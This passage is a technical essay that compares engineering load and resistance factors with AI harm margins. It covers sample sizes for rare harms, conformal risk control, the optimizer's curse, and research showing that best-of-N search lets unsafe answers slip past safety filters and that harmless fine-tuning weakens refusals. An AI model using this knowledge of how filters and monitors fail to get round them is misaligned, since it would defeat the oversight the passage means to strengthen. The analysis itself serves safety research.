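The lower targets copy what existing designs achieved, which for one steel beam was 2.0 in Boston and 1.5 in Los Angeles. They don't reflect a decision that people deserve less protection from earthquakes. The drafters suspected that real buildings are safer than calculated, partly because neighbouring members and cladding share the load. Rather than settle the matter themselves, they challenged the profession to justify the difference or raise the wind and earthquake loads. Calibrating to existing designs makes new designs consistent with old ones, but it can't show that the old ones were safe enough.

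To fit the factors, let Tᵢ be the nominal strength that gives exactly the target β in design situation i, and let Uᵢ be the strength that the proposed factors require. The drafters looked for the factors that minimise

Σ pᵢ(Tᵢ − Uᵢ)²

where pᵢ is a weight for how common the situation is. For steel, a live load twice the dead load got 35% of the weight, and one five times the dead load got 3%. The drafters had little data for these weights, but found that the results depended more on the range of situations than on the weights within it. The square counts a beam that is too strong as being just as bad as one that is too weak by the same amount. The drafters mention that another formula could penalise weakness more heavily. A developer who thinks that underestimated harm is worse than lost performance would want a formula of that sort.

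With the dead load factor held at 1.2, the best fit for steel beams under live load was a load factor of 2.10 and a resistance factor of 0.96. For snow, the best pair was 2.32 and 1.05. The drafters wanted one load factor for live load and snow, across all materials, so they chose 1.6 and refitted the resistance factor, which became 0.78 for steel beams under live load. This simplification changed the required strength of these beams only slightly. If the live load is twice the dead load, the simpler pair requires almost the same strength as the best-fit pair. It requires 9% more if the live load is half the dead load, and 3% less if the live load is five times the dead load.

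A dead load factor of about 1.10 fitted best, but the drafters kept 1.2 because they doubted engineers would accept a lower value.

Köhler describes a similar exercise for the Eurocodes, in which the target was the average β of designs under the existing code. In Köhler's beam example, separate factors brought β much closer to its target than a single factor did. The squared differences between β and the target, summed over a range of spans, came to 1.88 with the best single factor and 0.026 with the best set of three.

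### A misplaced margin in the American bridge code

A calibration can reach its target reliability even if the individual factors are wrong, as happened with the American bridge code. Its original drafters first set each load factor so that the factored load lay two standard deviations above the mean. They then chose resistance factors that brought the reliability index β to about 3.5. Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, point out that the factors should correspond to the design point, the most likely combination of load and strength at failure. For these bridges, the design point lies less than two standard deviations above the mean load. The load factors were therefore too high, and resistance factors that were also too high offset them. For steel girders, the resistance factor was 1.0, so the code did not reduce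 the calculated strength to allow for weak steel.

Factory-made girders, for example, weigh on average 3% more than their nominal weight, with a standard deviation of 8% of the mean. A girder two standard deviations above the mean therefore weighs 1.03 × 1.16, or about 1.19, times its nominal weight. Nowak and Iatsko found that the factor at the design point is only 1.05 to 1.10, which is 0.2 to 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. Traffic varies more than girder weight, so an unusually heavy girder is seldom a large part of the reason a bridge fails.

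They concluded that the best load and resistance factors are about 10% below those in the code. For steel girders, they recommend 1.20 for dead load instead of 1.25, 1.60 for traffic instead of 1.75, and a resistance factor of 0.90 instead of 1.0. Lowering both the load and resistance factors changes the required strength only slightly. If dead load and traffic are equal, the old rule requires a nominal strength of 3.00 times the dead load, and the new rule requires 3.11 times (2.80/0.90). Across the bridges they studied, the required strength rises by 3% to 5% and β stays near 3.5.

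The old factors worked because the drafters had fitted them to ordinary bridges. They would have given less protection with a new kind of girder whose strength varied much more. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by adding two standard deviations to the hazard out of habit and then adjusting the credit for safeguards until the total looked right. The result would suit only systems like those used in the adjustment.

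### Accepted practice without a record of failures

A developer could copy the Bureau's method by calculating how far below the harm limit its earlier, widely accepted chatbots stayed, and giving the next chatbot the same margin. This could work for common and visible harms such as insults, because users would complain within days if the margin were too small.

Relying on precedent works badly for rare disasters. Suppose that current safeguards leave a 2% chance each year that somebody uses a model to cause a catastrophe. Three years without one would then be 94% likely, so we could hardly distinguish this risk from zero after three quiet years. The next model may also be able to do more damage than earlier ones, so even a long record would apply only in part.

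### How many tests a rare harm needs

Instead of relying on history, a developer can test the system on cases that played no part in its training. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, it gets through all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs enough trials that a system at that limit would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

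0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 29,956

The developer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the number to about 47,000. For a limit of one in a million, the developer would need three million failure-free trials. At one minute per answer, grading 30,000 answers takes 500 hours, and grading three million would take 50,000 hours.

A system that meets the limit may also fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, its failure rate must be nearly sixty times lower than the limit. Testing with a small sample therefore requires a large extra margin, which the developer can shrink by running more tests.

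The trials must also be independent and the grading correct. If the testers made the 30,000 prompts by rewording each of 300 questions a hundred times, and the rewording never changes the outcome, the developer has only 300 independent trials, which support a limit of 1 in 100. If the graders overlook half of the harmful answers, 30,000 trials graded harmless support a limit of 2 in 10,000.

Engineers calculate a failure rate of 1 in 14,000 from the distributions of load and strength instead of testing 30,000 beams. The National Bureau of Standards' *Reliability Basis of Load and Resistance Factors for Reinforced Concrete Design* (1978) warns that means and variances may be grossly inadequate to describe the extremes that determine the failure rate. A developer who extrapolates from ordinary harm scores to disastrous ones also needs fewer tests, but has the same uncertainty about the extremes.

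### Conformal risk control

Many systems have a setting that makes them more cautious, such as the cutoff above which a filter blocks an answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, showed how to choose such a setting from data without assuming any particular distribution. Let λ be the setting, with higher values more cautious. The developer collects n calibration cases with known outcomes and works out the loss Lᵢ(λ) that case i would cause at each setting. No loss exceeds B. The developer then picks the lowest λ for which

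(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The extra B makes the calculation pessimistic, because adding it amounts to assuming the worst possible loss on the next case.

Suppose the loss is 1 when a harmful answer gets past the filter and 0 otherwise, α is 1%, and the developer has 999 labelled answers. The total loss plus 1 must be at most 10, so the developer can loosen the filter until it lets through nine harmful answers. With only 99 labelled answers, it can't let any through. Incorrect labels invalidate the guarantee, whereas inaccurate harm scores only make the filter block more good answers.

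The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as the cases having the same joint distribution in any order. The next case is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1 pooled cases, so its expected loss is their average loss, which the inequality keeps within α. Exchangeability fails if people ask different questions after release or attackers study the filter. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) identifies the dependence on exchangeability as a limitation, since real conditions may violate it.

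The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. In the example with 999 answers, about 46% of such sets would give a cutoff whose true rate is above 1%, though usually not by much. A condition in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) implies that a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs about 10,000 calibration cases. That is a third of the number needed for direct testing, but it gives less certainty, because the chosen cutoff still has a 37% chance of exceeding the limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares this method with a stricter one that keeps the risk within the limit with a stated high probability. The stricter method sets a more cautious threshold and typically needs more data, and the paper suggests it where a single violation would have serious consequences.

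Another condition is that more caution must never increase the loss. A filter that blocks urgent first-aid advice breaks this condition if the developer counts the harm of refusals, as earlier sections recommended. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B when this condition fails. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) restores the guarantee by using a stricter target. If leaving one case out of the calibration data can raise the expected loss by at most s, the developer must aim for α − s instead of α. With a limit of 1% and an s of 0.2%, the target is 0.8%. A method whose chosen setting changes sharply when one case changes has a large s and needs a large margin.

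### Conformal methods in language models and agents

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, applied the method to helpfulness and harm. In their system, a language model scores candidate replies for helpfulness alone. If the best reply leads by more than a threshold, the system uses it. Otherwise, a more cautious judge chooses among the leading replies. They tested the system on 3,552 pairs in which the more helpful reply was also the more harmful. Over 30 trials with 500 calibration pairs each, average harm stayed within each of the six budgets they tried. At the same level of harm, the system also gave more helpful replies than random switching between the model and the judge.

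These were favourable conditions. The calibration and test pairs came from the same collection, so they were exchangeable by design. The cautious judge used the collection's own severity labels, so it made no errors by that measure. The system also only had to choose between two finished replies.

For agents that operate a phone, *CORA* (2026) sets a threshold on each action's predicted risk. The paper says a 1% budget ensures that, on average, at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But its formula counts harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, including those the system blocks. If the system blocks half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful while the formula's 1% limit still holds.

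Budgets can also differ within one action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives each type of field in an AI agent's tool calls its own threshold and risk budget. A developer might allow less risk for the account that receives a payment than for the note attached to it. Field types with too few calibration examples share a threshold with other high-risk fields. This is unequal pessimism within the harm constraint, though somebody still has to choose the budgets.

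Sometimes no threshold can meet the target without a great many refusals. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers a limit on the error rate among the answers that a model gives. Suppose its error rate would be μ if it answered everything, the limit is α, and it answers a share p of the questions. In the best case, it would have got every declined question wrong. Then μ can be no more than αp + (1 − p), so the share it declines must be at least

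(μ − α)/(1 − α)

On one test of finding names in text, a large model with an average error of 24% had to decline at least 15.6% of cases to meet a 10% limit. A smaller model with an error of 42% had to decline at least 35.6%. A developer can calculate these minimums before choosing any threshold.

Kotte also examined what happens when exchangeability fails. Thresholds calibrated on one dataset missed the target on another in 14 of 16 tests, all in settings where the base error exceeded the limit. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not reduce the number of misses. A separate monitor that had access to the outcome of every case correctly certified none of the 16.

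Exchangeability also fails when the developer retrains the model, because the new model writes different answers from the one that supplied the data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by reweighting data from an older, safe model. If the new model gives a certain answer five times as often as the old one, any harm from that answer counts five times. The method caps this ratio to keep the new model's behaviour close to the old one's, and uses the data to decide how high the cap can go. The correction assumes that the users and the rest of the environment stay the same.

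### Margins from stated losses

Conformal risk control turns a limit α into a setting, but the developer still has to choose α. One way is to assign a loss to each kind of error, as in the quantile rule, and choose the α that minimises the total expected loss.

Suppose each extra unit of β causes a loss of c in performance and delay, and a failure causes a loss of H. The total expected loss is c × β + H × (probability of failure), which is lowest when the height of the standard normal curve at β equals c/H. If H is 1,000 times c, the best β is about 3.5, which gives a failure probability of about 1 in 3,700; if H is 10,000 times c, the best β is about 4.1, which gives about 1 in 43,000. So if two people's estimates of H differ by this factor of 10, the failure probabilities they accept will differ by a factor of about 12.

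Structural engineers have not settled such values either. According to Köhler, EN 1990 lists four considerations for choosing a reliability level: how a structure might fail, the consequences, public aversion to failure, and the expense of reducing the risk. Only the consequences are divided into formal classes. The fifty-year target for the reliability index rises from 3.8 for ordinary buildings to 4.3 for those whose failure would have the most serious consequences.

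To use this method for AI, people would have to agree on the cost of a leaked medical record, a needless refusal and a small chance of an epidemic. Without agreement, a developer may instead tune the numbers until the system behaves well in experiments. HC-RLHF's two coefficients were set this way. The method is still useful for harms with a market price, such as a fraudulent payment, and for showing which disagreement matters most.

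### Sharing one risk among several limits

A system usually has more than one harm limit, and the people affected may care about the chance that it breaks at least one of them. By Boole's inequality, that chance is no greater than the sum of the chances of breaking each limit. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this to divide a total risk into a budget for each limit, with the budgets adding up to no more than the total.

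The bound holds whether or not the failures share a cause. If each of two limits has a 1.5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is at most 3%. It is 2.98% if the failures are independent, but only 1.5% if the same mistake always breaks both limits, in which case the designer has been twice as strict as necessary. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), a study of power grids, criticises the bound for this excess strictness and notes that even the best division of the total doesn't remove it. For an AI system whose harms often have common causes, the bound may sacrifice some performance, but it doesn't require guessing how the failures are related.

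Giving every limit the same risk budget wastes more. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits Ono and Williams with the idea, from 2008, of treating risk as a resource to allocate where it does the most good. Their planner finds the best plan under the current budgets and compares each budget with the risk the plan takes. It then moves some of the surplus from limits that use much less than their budgets to limits that use all of theirs, and plans again.

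Suppose a hospital robot must pass one narrow place and two wide ones, with a total collision risk of at most 3%. Its position error has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If each place is allowed a 1% risk, the robot must aim to stay 23.3 centimetres from any obstacle, which slows it down at the narrow place. At the wide places, its fastest route is already 30 centimetres from the wall, where the risk is only 0.13%. The table shows what happens if each round moves half the remaining unused risk at the wide places to the narrow one.

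| Round | Budget for the narrow place | Budget for each wide place | Distance required at the narrow place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00% | 1.00% | 23.3 cm |
| 1 | 1.87% | 0.57% | 20.8 cm |
| 2 | 2.30% | 0.35% | 20.0 cm |
| Limit | 2.73% | 0.13% | 19.2 cm |

The robot gains four centimetres of room at the narrow place, and the total never exceeds 3%. *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) describes a version that repeats these rounds until the plan's cost hardly changes. The method needs a first plan that already satisfies every budget, as *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) points out. That paper's method can start from a plan that exceeds some budgets, and it gives the surplus to those budgets first.

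Adding up the probabilities treats every violation as equally bad. That is reasonable for the robot's three similar collisions, but not for a chatbot that could give a rude reply or recommend a lethal dose. The method also shifts risk to whichever limit improves performance most when loosened, which may be the one that protects the most vulnerable users. A developer could weight each probability by the severity of the harm and cap the probability of violating each limit so that reallocation can't raise it too far.

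### Who sets the target

None of these methods determines how much risk is acceptable. For American buildings, committees made that decision. The committee responsible for the load standard included researchers, building officials and representatives of industry, professional organisations and trade associations. It could adopt the National Bureau of Standards' proposal only by ballot, after public discussion.

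Drafters at the National Bureau of Standards left the final choice of β and of the resistance factors to a separate committee for each material, because those committees had the expertise. The committees were not fully independent of the industries concerned. The Bureau had noted in 1978 that American concrete and steel organisations had traditionally developed their own safety criteria, and that safety levels had become inconsistent as a result.

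AI developers are now in a similar position but face less outside control. The EU Code of Practice leaves the first choice of tiers and margin to each company, and the companies' thresholds already differ.

The strongest argument for letting developers choose is that they know their systems best and can act quickly. Committees can be very slow. The 2014 edition of the American bridge code still used factors that drew on a 1975 Canadian survey of fewer than 10,000 trucks. When Nowak and Iatsko recalculated them, they had records of 34 million vehicles.

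But a developer pays the whole cost of a larger margin and suffers only part of the harm it prevents. Suppose the full harm of a failure is 10,000 times the cost of one more unit of β, and the developer would bear a tenth of that harm. By the calculation above, even an honest developer who makes no mistakes will choose a β of about 3.5 instead of 4.1 and accept about twelve times the risk. Legal liability could reduce this gap, but not for a disaster that would bankrupt the company.

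Papers on conformal risk control usually let the user choose α. This suits a phone owner deciding how much risk to take with their own files, but is less suitable for other people if the phone's agent can message them or spend their money.

As a compromise based on the Bureau's division of work, a public body could set the acceptable rate of each serious harm and the assumptions about who will attack a system and how often, and developers could choose their own safeguards and show that these meet the target. The Bureau also published its statistics, charts and computer program so that any committee could work out its own factors. If a developer published the equivalent data, outsiders could check whether its margin meets its target, even if it had chosen the target itself.

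## Margins lost to optimisation

A safety margin that is large enough for one fixed design can fail when a system searches through many candidates, such as a chatbot's draft answers, a robot's possible routes or successive versions of a model in training. The more candidates the system scores, the more likely it is that a large scoring error will make a bad one look good.

Suppose a filter accepts a chatbot's answer only if a cost model estimates its cost to be at least two standard deviations below the harm limit. The model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The chatbot writes 100 answers whose true cost is exactly at the limit, so none has any real margin. Each answer has a 2.3% chance of passing, because the model must underestimate its cost by at least two standard deviations. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. On average,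 the model underestimates the cost of an answer that passes by 2.4 standard deviations.

Answers over the limit also pass if there are enough of them. When the true cost is one standard deviation above the limit, each answer has only a 0.13% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 passes is 74%.

Decision theorists call the general effect the *optimizer's curse*. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, apply it to constraints, for example when a planner must choose a maintenance schedule that stays within a limit on crew hours. Even if the estimate of crew hours for each schedule is right on average, the schedules that appear to meet the limit are disproportionately those whose hours the planner underestimated.

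The effect depends on the cost model's errors differing between answers. If the model underrates all 100 answers by the same amount, they pass or fail together, and the chance that any passes stays at 2.3%. A hundred rewordings of one answer may therefore use up little more of the margin than that answer alone.

### How fast the margin must grow

To keep the chance of any false pass at 2.3%, the developer must lower each candidate's chance of falsely passing as the number of candidates grows. The table shows the margin required for two kinds of error. In the heavy-tailed case, the probability of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x³, scaled so that a margin of 2 again gives a single candidate a 2.3% chance of falsely passing.

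| Candidates at the limit | Chance that one passes a margin of 2 | Margin needed, normal errors | Margin needed, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 21% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 90% | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 4.6 | 43 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 5.5 | 199 |

For normally distributed errors, the required margin grows slowly with the number of candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that the largest of N standard normal draws averages at most √(2 ln N), and close to that when N is large. No fixed margin works for an unlimited search, but 5.5 standard deviations is enough for a search known to be limited to a million candidates. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, a hundredfold increase in candidates multiplies the required margin by about 4.6, so the margin soon becomes too large for any useful answer to meet.

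A stricter filter may also stop selecting for safety at all. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider candidates with a true value V and an independent scoring error X, and accept only those for which V + X is at least a threshold t. If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, then as t rises, the average V of the accepted candidates falls back to the average for all candidates. If the tail of X is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V of the accepted candidates grows without bound.

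The theorem concerns reward, but V could equally be the true distance below a harm limit. If V and the error X are both normal with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, the true distance is on average half the apparent one, so an answer that seems to be 6 units below the limit is on average 3 below. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the cost model's estimate is probably badly wrong for any answer that looks extraordinarily safe.

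Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but does not prove it, and cost models may behave differently. The theorem also assumes that errors are independent of true value, which the researchers doubt is true in practice. They note that a bounded score cannot have heavy tails. But if a cost model with scores from 0 to 1 gives one harmful answer in 10,000 a score of exactly 0, no margin will stop that answer without rejecting every other answer too.

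Kim and Jang avoid the problem of tails by estimating how often each candidate's cost exceeds the budget instead of by how much. Suppose there are M candidates and n independent cost samples for each. Their inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − η, no candidate's true chance of exceeding the budget is more than

√(ln(2M/η)/(2n))

above the estimate. With 1,000 samples each and an η of 5%, this allowance is 4.3 percentage points for one candidate, 6.4 for 100 and 8.0 for 10,000. It holds for any distribution of costs, but only if the samples come from the true distribution. As with HC-RLHF, more samples can't correct the cost model's own mistakes.

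### Safety hacking in best-of-N selection

A chatbot usually sends only one answer, so a harmful answer that gets past the safety filter reaches the user only if it also has a higher estimated reward than the safe ones. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses how often this happens when a model writes N independent answers to a prompt. A learned safety model discards answers with a safety score below a threshold, and the system returns the remaining answer with the highest estimated reward, or nothing if none remains. Both the safety model and the reward model can be wrong. *Safety hacking* occurs when the system returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter.

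Pick any reward level t. Let a be the probability that a single answer is safe, passes the filter and has an estimated reward above t, and let b be the same probability for an unsafe answer. Then the probability of safety hacking is at least

(1 − a)ᴺ − (1 − a − b)ᴺ

The lower bound is the chance that no safe answer scores above t while at least one unsafe answer that passed the filter does. If 1% of answers are unsafe ones that pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, this bound is 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. A similar argument gives an upper bound.

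The probability approaches 1 as N grows if the reward level t can rise with N so that Na tends to zero and Nb grows without limit. This means the highest scores come almost entirely from unsafe answers. If true rewards are bounded, this happens whenever the reward model's errors are normal with a larger standard deviation for unsafe answers than for safe ones, so heavy tails are not necessary.

Low average error does not prevent safety hacking either. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible answers, an unsafe one with probability ε and a safe one. The reward model scores the unsafe answer slightly higher. The average errors of both models shrink as ε does, but the system still returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears among the samples. If ε is 0.1%, 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of safety hacking. If a stricter filter reduced ε to 0.01%, 30,000 samples would give the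 same chance.

Their simulation has three classes of answer. Safe answers that pass the filter make up 39%, unsafe answers that pass make up 1%, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe answers that pass. The rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 for both classes that pass, safety hacking disappeared by 32 samples, because safe answers had the higher true reward and the search selected them.

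The experiment with real language models used 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, generated 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and Beaver, a reward model from the Safe RLHF project, ranked those that passed. The researchers used a separate classifier from HarmBench to determine which answers were unsafe. They then repeated the selection with a different reward model, Skywork, and with a different filter, ShieldGemma. The rates below exclude cases in which no answer passed the filter.

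| Filter and reward model | Safety hacking, N = 1 | Safety hacking, N = 256 | Part at N = 256 where a safe answer had also passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 13.8% |

With Beaver, most failures at N = 256 occurred because an unsafe answer had a higher estimated reward than an available safe one. Replacing Beaver with Skywork reversed the trend, with the same answers and filter. This is probably because Dai and colleagues trained Beaver's reward on helpfulness alone, so a thorough answer to a dangerous question could score well. Separating helpfulness from harm, as Safe RLHF does, lets developers set a margin for each, but the reward model may then do nothing to prevent harmful answers from being selected.

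These increases are far smaller than in the simulation. The prompts were all adversarial, so ordinary users would presumably see lower rates. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, and the results of a search through 256 answers might include some of those mistakes. The comparison between reward models is more convincing than any single rate, because both runs used the same answers and labels.

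### Selecting less aggressively

Wachi and colleagues propose a remedy, *constrained pessimistic sampling*, that limits how strongly the system favours high rewards. It clips each estimated reward r to a fixed range, then gives every answer that passed the filter a weight of

max(0, (r − λ)/β)

The developer picks β. The algorithm finds the λ that makes the weights average one, then chooses an answer at random in proportion to its weight. Suppose four answers pass, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a β of 1, their chances of being chosen are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With a β of 10, they are 21%, 24%, 26% and 29%, so reward has little effect on the choice. Ordinary best-of-N always picks the answer with reward 4.

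If a share u of the answers that pass the filter is unsafe and R is the width of the clipped range, the probability of safety hacking is at most

u + √((R/β) × u(1 − u))

however many answers the model writes. In the simulation, u was 2.5% and R/β was 4, which gives a bound of about 34%. The measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%, so the bound was very loose there. A smaller β weakens the protection. At 8,192 samples, the rate was 4.2% with a β of 0.1 and 15% with a β of 0.02.

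The method can't remove unsafe answers that the filter lets through, and it can do worse than ordinary best-of-N selection. With Skywork and 256 answers, its safety hacking rate was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N, because Skywork's rankings favoured safe answers and the method partly ignored those rankings. The analysis covers only independent samples. An agent that revises its plan after seeing each score might find the filter's mistakes faster, though Wachi and colleagues did not test this.

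### When a limit on search helps

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for a general limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. They draw on mathematical work about optimising a score that imperfectly represents a goal. If the goal has a heavier tail than the scoring error, a higher score still means a better result. As the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Since nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose system, developers can't measure these tails and don't know when optimisation becomes harmful. Maier and colleagues therefore recommend stopping training early, to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

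Their argument is strongest for goals that nobody can grade. When people can grade the results, a developer can sometimes find the point where more optimisation starts to lower quality. *Whether or Where?* (2026) considers best-of-N selection when answers with higher estimated reward are truly better up to some rank and worse beyond it. The average true quality of the selected answer then has a single peak as N increases, so the developer can stop once one more sample no longer helps. A mixture of easy and hard prompts may have several peaks, and each group then needs its own limit on N.

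*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues that found such a peak. True performance declined once best-of-N selection passed a critical number of samples. But the number of samples that maximises performance may not keep harm within its limit. To check a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer would need a new set of the 30,000 failure-free trials calculated earlier for each N.

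A cap on search limits performance, and some systems don't need one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-N is close to the best possible method, given the same samples and scores, for winning as many comparisons as possible against another model's answers. It is not the best method for maximising average reward. But a win rate doesn't measure how bad the losing answers are, so a chatbot could win 99% of comparisons and give lethal advice in the rest.

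Developers often measure optimisation by how far it moves a system from its starting behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a known bound on this distance for best-of-N, ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.6 for 100 samples and 4.5 for 256. But Wahi shows that distance alone can't rank systems by their vulnerability. A small change may concentrate on an easily reached scoring mistake, while a large one may move the system toward answers that are scored accurately. If the reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and more search does no harm.

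Wahi also describes an automated search over a system's written instructions. One revision adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not change the system's precision at finding defects. Capping only the number of answers per prompt would not have limited this search.

A cap is therefore most useful when unsafe answers get most of the highest rewards. A developer can check this by having people label a sample of answers that passed the filter, then comparing the top reward scores of the safe and unsafe ones. If the safe answers have higher top scores, as they did with Skywork, a tight cap may increase harm.

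### Errors in the model of the world

A system that considers only one plan and does no search can still break a limit because it wrongly predicts where its actions lead. As with the robot and the crowded corridor, this error is separate from any error in estimating the cost or the distance to a limit.

Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, compared the two kinds of error in a simple simulation. Their planner generates many sequences of moves, keeps those that best meet a ranked list of constraints, and generates new ones like them. It had to guide a point around a disc to a goal without leaving a square. With exact information, it reached the goal and kept to both limits.

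When the researchers added random noise to the planner's estimates of its distance from the limits, the planner became too cautious and never reached the goal. The same happened when they used a learned estimate trained on only half the square. When they gave the planner exact distances but a wrong model of its own speed, it reached the goal but broke the limits in three of five runs.

Part of the caution may come from the rule that a plan must keep a positive margin at every step. If the noise is independent at each of eight steps and has a standard deviation of 0.35, as in this test, the lowest of the eight estimates is on average about 0.5 too low. Noise can therefore make any one plan look worse, because the plan must pass every check. It can also make a bad plan look acceptable when the planner considers many plans, because each has a chance to pass. Which effect is larger depends on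 the planner. An estimate that always overstated the distance to the disc would presumably cause collisions.

Search can also worsen errors in a system's model of the world. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict the results of actions, warns that a planner may favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A margin based only on errors in measuring distance would not cover these prediction errors, so the developer also needs to compare predicted movements with real ones, especially for the plans the system chooses.

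### Change after calibration

A margin can disappear without any search if the system or its users change after the developer has set it. HC-RLHF, for example, assumes that people will keep sending the same kinds of prompts. Further training can also weaken refusals, even when the new data look harmless.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning made both models substantially less safe, although the decline was smaller than after training on harmful data. A method designed to preserve the internal patterns behind refusals kept much more of the original safety and still performed competitively on the mathematics. A company that adapts a chatbot to teach arithmetic could therefore reduce the chatbot's harm margin without changing its harm limit.

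*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes such losses to damage to an internal mechanism that produces refusals. The models it studies start with an attack success rate near zero on a standard set of harmful requests, but that rate doesn't measure how much margin they have to lose. Two models may both refuse every test prompt even though slight retraining would make only one of them start to comply. A developer could estimate the margin by fine-tuning copies of the model on harmless tasks and testing how quickly refusals weaken.

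Calibrating after the last round of training avoids the need to estimate this loss. But a company that publishes a model's weights can't require anyone who retrains the model to recalibrate, so it would have to include an allowance for retraining in the original margin.

### Why the two margins depend on each other

The argument for unequal pessimism assumed that developers can adjust the task and harm margins separately. They can set the two margins to different values, but a system that pursues reward more strongly uses up more of the harm margin. In the earlier example of correlated errors, the reward model overrated the chosen answer by 1.5 standard deviations, and the harm margin had to be about 2.8. If the system picks the best of 100 equally good answers, the average overrating is 2.5 standard deviations and the required harm margin is about 3.3. For the best of 10,000, the average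 overrating is about 3.9 and the required margin is about 4.0.

The task and harm margins can therefore still differ in size, but the developer has to choose the harm margin for a stated amount of search, then test the filter, the reward model and the number of samples together. In Wachi and colleagues' first system, testing the filter on randomly chosen answers would have shown a failure rate of 9.1%, but users of the version with 256 samples would have faced a rate of 13.4%. If an engineer later increases the number of samples to improve quality, the old harm margin is no longer as reliable as stated.

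This also weakens the earlier case for acting on the median reward without pessimism about the task, because that case considered only the loss in quality. If unsafe answers tend to have the most overrated rewards, some pessimism about reward also prevents harm. In that case, the developer should give up some task performance by being more pessimistic about reward before making the filter so strict that it blocks ordinary questions about medicines.

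## Margins lost in organisations

The engineer who increases the number of samples to improve quality may not know that this uses up part of the harm margin. Organisations lose margins in much the same way, through decisions that look reasonable at the time and leave the written rule unchanged. Accident investigators have documented several ways this happens.

### Success taken as proof of excess

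According to Ellingwood's history for NIST, factors of safety generally fell in the century after engineers began to make formal structural calculations. Some of the decline was justified, because better calculations and more uniform steel reduce the margin needed. American rules for steel that yielded at 33,000 pounds per square inch allowed a stress of 18,000 in 1923 and 20,000 in 1936, which lowered the factor from 1.83 to 1.65. But a long run without failures also tempts engineers to make unjustified cuts. Ellingwood writes that engineers occasionally become overconfident, or build beyond the state of the art, and then structures fail.

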